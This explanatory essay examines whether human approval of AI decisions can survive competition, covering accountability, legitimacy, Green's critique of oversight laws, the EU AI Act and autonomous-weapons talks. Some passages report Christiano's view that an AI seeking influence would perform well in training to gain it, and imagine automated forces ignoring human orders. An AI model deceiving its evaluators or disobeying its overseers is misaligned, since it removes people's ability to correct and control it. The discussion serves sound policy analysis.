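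Insurers A and B each earn more by dropping their reviewers, whatever the other does. Both therefore drop them and earn 7 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had kept them. A fine of 5 for dropping reviewers would make keeping them the better choice for both. An insurer that dropped them would earn 9 instead of 10 if its rival kept them, and 2 instead of 4 if its rival didn't.

If the fine applies only to A, A keeps its reviewers and earns 4, while B drops them and earns 14. Christiano expects the same to happen to a country that holds back alone. The journalist Andrew Marr argues similarly in *Andy Burnham's AI ambitions would give even Churchill pause* that if politicians ordered the leading Western companies to halt AI, the technology would leap ahead in China.

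The table assumes that both insurers are worse off once neither has reviewers, perhaps because fraud rises or customers stop trusting them. If each earned 12 without reviewers, neither would have reason to regret dropping them. The competition argument describes a harm only if human approval has a benefit but each company loses too little by dropping it to want to keep it. That benefit could go to customers or the public and not appear in the companies' profits.

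In chess, rules have kept people playing without engines where officials could enforce those rules. Players in ordinary tournaments sit in the same hall, where officials can look for hidden devices. Correspondence players compete from home, where officials can't watch them, and are allowed to use engines.

A rule that somebody must approve each AI decision is hard to enforce, like a ban on engines in correspondence chess, because an inspector can see the signature but not whether anyone read the case. LexBlog's *AI Security* (2026), a commentary for lawyers, says that when the reviewer becomes a bottleneck, organisations respond by reducing review, "sometimes informally". The prediction that human approval will disappear may therefore prove right in practice, even if the formal requirement remains.

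Kulveit and colleagues doubt that rules will hold, even if every competitor has to follow them at first, because companies that profit from replacing people will use their growing wealth to influence the governments that write the rules. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this. Hendrycks still recommends regulation and institutions that encourage cooperation. He also imagines a happier story in which one trustworthy laboratory dominates the market, so competition doesn't weaken its good intentions, but he thinks it highly improbable.

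### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

Everything so far treats the person as a way to get better decisions. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) argues that policymakers make the same assumption too often. They notice something an algorithm does badly and add a person to make up for it, as if the pair would automatically have the strengths of both. The paper calls this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old engineers' phrase, "men are better at, machines are better at". It asks policymakers to decide first which of many possible roles the person should play. Some of these roles would still matter if the AI never made a mistake.

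One reason to keep human approval is accountability. When a decision ruins somebody's life, they may want a person who has to explain it and can lose a job or a court case over it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes the "responsibility gaps" that automated systems can leave, and the idea of meaningful human control that researchers developed in response. That idea concerns how much influence a person should have over an action and how well they must understand what they are doing.

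An officer who signs 300 decisions an hour has little influence over them and little understanding of them. The signature gives the public someone to blame, but the people who chose the system and set the officer's workload had far more control over the result. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes making those people answer for it, which provides accountability without involving a person in every decision.

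Another reason is *legitimacy*, the idea that a decision about someone should come from a process they can reasonably accept. People may find a refusal of benefits or bail acceptable only if a person has listened to them. European law gives people a "right to obtain human intervention" in certain automated decisions. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* points out the lack of guidance on how to judge the quality of that later review.

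*How AI can Learn from the Law* (Cohen, Babic and Gerke, 2023) proposes that the AI decide first and a human expert review only the decisions that people appeal. In the invented York insurance office, the system alone got 900 of each day's 1,000 claims right, and the officer could check only 80. If the system rejects 300 claims and a quarter of those claimants appeal, the officer has 75 cases to review, and the other 925 claimants don't have to wait for him.

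Appeals leave many errors uncorrected, however. Suppose 60 of the 100 wrong decisions are refusals, and half of those claimants appeal. The officer then sees 30 of the day's errors. The other 30 people wrongly refused never appeal, perhaps because they don't know they can, and the 40 people wrongly paid have no reason to complain. An appeal system can therefore give everyone the chance of a hearing, but the office also needs random checks to find out how accurate the AI is.

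People also have a claim to choose their own goals. A cancer patient may prefer six months at home to nine months in hospital. An AI might predict both figures perfectly and still have no special authority on which the patient should want. The choice depends on what the patient values, so in making it the patient is not checking the AI's answer.

An AI could eventually become very good at predicting what patients would choose. People who care only about patients getting the outcome they prefer might then see no need to ask them. Others would say the choice belongs to the patient even if the AI could predict it. Evidence about the AI's accuracy can't settle this disagreement. Kulveit and colleagues apply this second view to society, and would count it as an enormous loss if people stayed rich but could no longer direct the economy towards purposes they had chosen.

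People can set some goals in advance, as the Air Force commander could, but they often find out what they want only when they face a particular case.

Finally, someone may need to *correct an AI whose aims are wrong*. Christiano argues that a good record is poor evidence of an AI's aims, because an AI seeking influence would do well in training to get it. He also warns that testing for systems that "seem nice" rewards those best at seeming nice. If he is right, the power to refuse or reverse an AI's decisions can be worth keeping even after years without a visible mistake.

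Human approval also has limits as a protection against AI systems with bad aims. Christiano thinks people can restrain such a system only while they understand something it doesn't, and that they will otherwise need other machines to do it. He imagines military leaders giving an order that automated forces ignore. An approval step protects people from bad aims only if a refusal stops the system, and if the organisation can manage without the system for long enough to make the refusal credible. A hospital that has dismissed its radiologists, for example, can't easily switch off the AI that reads its scans.

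### Oversight that people can't carry out

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, objects to the laws meant to put these reasons into practice. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), he examined 40 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government. The policies depend on people being able to do this, and he found that the evidence suggests they can't. He also argues that the requirement legitimises flawed and controversial algorithms and lets agencies and their suppliers avoid responsibility for harm, because an agency can answer criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision.

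Green told the Financial Times that when an algorithm bans people's Gmail accounts, the human overseers are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, and they may not be good at judging such decisions anyway (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

The experiments on checking mostly support Green, but they don't show that oversight always fails. The law students who reviewed debt cases caught more defects with a well-designed assistant than without it. Crootof and colleagues would say that the law should cover such details. They want policymakers to stop "carelessly placing a human in the loop" and to regulate the person, the machine and their working conditions as one system. A rule could set a minimum time per case, or require an agency to plant known errors and publish how many its reviewers catch.

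A defender of the existing rules could also reply that, without them, an agency might keep the same algorithm and dismiss the reviewers, who at least catch some errors. Green's own proposal addresses this by requiring agencies to justify using the algorithm at all and to give evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would review both before the agency could start using the algorithm. An algorithm that needs oversight but that nobody can oversee would then not go into use.

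The objection also partly applies to reasons such as accountability and legitimacy. A claimant may value a hearing even from an officer who is less accurate than the AI, but an officer who approves every recommendation without reading it hasn't given the claimant one.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for automation bias, reject or reverse its output, and stop it. Another article requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

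For most systems, Article 14 does not require a person to approve every decision, so a person on the loop can satisfy it. It is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces on camera to a database. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

Green's objection applies to part of this article. Recchia and colleagues told their participants that the AI was sometimes wrong, but doing research still made them more confident in its wrong answers. Making overseers aware of automation bias may therefore do little unless they also have the time and evidence to check the AI's answers.

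These duties are also not in force yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Governments have made less progress on weapons. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. On November 21, 2026, its member states agreed that a group of government experts should spend two years developing an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding.

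According to a 2025 CCW document, the previous mandate only told the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". The new mandate goes further, but the UN secretary-general had wanted a finished, binding treaty by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states had supported a call in the UN General Assembly to negotiate an instrument. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel. If the fear is that a state that keeps people in control will lose to one that doesn't, these are among the countries whose participation would matter most.

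The experts also have to agree on what control means. At their September 2025 session, they debated the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", as Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports. The phrase could mean that a commander approves each target, or only that a commander has chosen the types of target and the area beforehand. The second reading would permit weapons to strike people whom no one has individually considered. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with limits on the rest.

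Britain has called for a broader principle. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
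- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is used for good and kept from bad actors.

Burnham's guardrail is that people can tell when something is going wrong and step in. This describes a person on the loop, so a company could meet the guardrail without anyone approving individual decisions. But the company would have to show that its people can notice a problem in time, which OpenAI's people did not do before the Hugging Face break-in.

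Burnham wants governments to agree to a "Manchester Compact" based on these guardrails at the G20 summit on November 27 and 28, 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute told him that the speed of AI progress is "highly uncertain", but that on the current path AI could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it. Amodei, who thinks the centaur phase may be brief, has also proposed legislation with independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development.

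The leading American companies have signed an agreement with the White House to develop AI responsibly, but NPR notes that it is nonbinding. Marr supports Burnham's aim but doubts that he can achieve it, because control would need both the United States and China, and President Trump is "not interested". Both countries belong to the G20, but agreements at its summits aren't legally binding.
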